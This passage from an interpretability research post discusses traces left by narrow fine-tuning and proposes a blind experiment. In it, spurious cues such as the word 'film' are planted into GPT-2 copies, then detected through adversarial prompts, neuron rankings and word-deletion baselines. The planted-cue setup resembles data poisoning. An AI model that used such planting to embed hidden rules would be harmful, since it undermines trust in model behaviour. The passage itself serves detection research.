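Minder and colleagues warn against expecting the same in ordinary training. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model lowers its loss by representing that subject all the time. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but two of the three better on ordinary text. Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, and with an equal amount, the agents could no longer identify the training reliably. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

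The method also reveals the topic of the training data rather than the rule the model learned from it. In the "film" example, it might produce "cinema", "actor" and "review" whether the model had learned to respond to sentiment or to the word "film".

### An experiment that would test the whole argument

Nobody seems to have started with a ranking from adversarial prompts, predicted a wrong rule from it and then checked the prediction on natural inputs. GPT-2 small would be large enough for a first attempt, and Eshuijs and colleagues have already shown how to plant the cue. The experiment could run as follows:

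1. One researcher fine-tunes 20 copies of the model on reviews. In ten of them, a word such as "film" appears only in positive reviews, with a different word for each copy. In the other ten, the same words are equally common in both kinds of review. The strength of the cue should vary, because a cue in 1% of reviews may be too easy to find.
2. A second researcher, who doesn't know which copies have a false cue, searches for small changes to reviews that change the model's answer. The search may replace any word or misspell it, and has no list of suspicious words.
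3. The second researcher ranks the neurons of each copy by standardised shift and by shift times gradient, then reads ordinary text that activates the top ones.
4. Before seeing any test reviews, the second researcher writes down which copies have a false cue, what it is, which reviews they will mislabel and how the answers will change when the top 20 neurons receive activations from a review without the cue.
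5. Both researchers test these predictions on reviews by real people in which the cue and the opinion disagree, such as hostile reviews that say "film" and enthusiastic ones that say "movie".

The ten copies without a false cue are essential because a neuron that detects the word "film" will probably shift in those copies too. If a method can't be used to distinguish them from the copies with a false cue, it has found a word detector. Identifying at least 15 of the 20 copies correctly would be a reasonable standard for the first prediction, since guessing would achieve that only about 2% of the time.

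The patching test needs matched random neurons for comparison, and it should also check the direction of the errors. Patching the top neurons should make answers follow opinion more closely on the conflicting reviews and leave accuracy on other reviews about the same. If accuracy fell on all reviews, that would mean the patch had damaged the model's general ability to do the task.

The hardest competitor may be a method that ignores neurons altogether. For each word $w$ in a review, the researcher can delete it and measure

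$$y(\text{review}) - y(\text{review without } w).$$

A word that has a large positive effect in reviews of every kind is an obvious candidate for a spurious cue. Checking for such words would find the cue almost immediately in the "film" example. Eshuijs and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tried to distinguish planted names from random ones. LIME, which repeatedly alters the input and observes the output, did about as well by AUROC as their method based on attention heads. The attention-head method separated the scores more widely and needed one run per review instead of 3,000, but it did not reveal a cue that couldn't be found from the outputs.

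A neuron ranking should therefore have to predict the errors on conflicting reviews better than word deletion and the model's confidence do, or equally well with much less computation. It might be more likely to do so for a cue that doesn't depend on any single word, such as formal writing or the order in which a reviewer mentions the plot and the actors. Deleting one word at a time would barely affect such a cue, but a few neurons might still respond to it.

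If the test works with planted cues, the researchers should repeat it with plenty of unrelated text mixed into the fine-tuning data, because Minder and colleagues' results suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a model's learned behaviour unusually easy to detect. They could then train a small model from scratch with the false cue scattered through its ordinary training data, which is closer to how a model would learn a wrong rule by accident.
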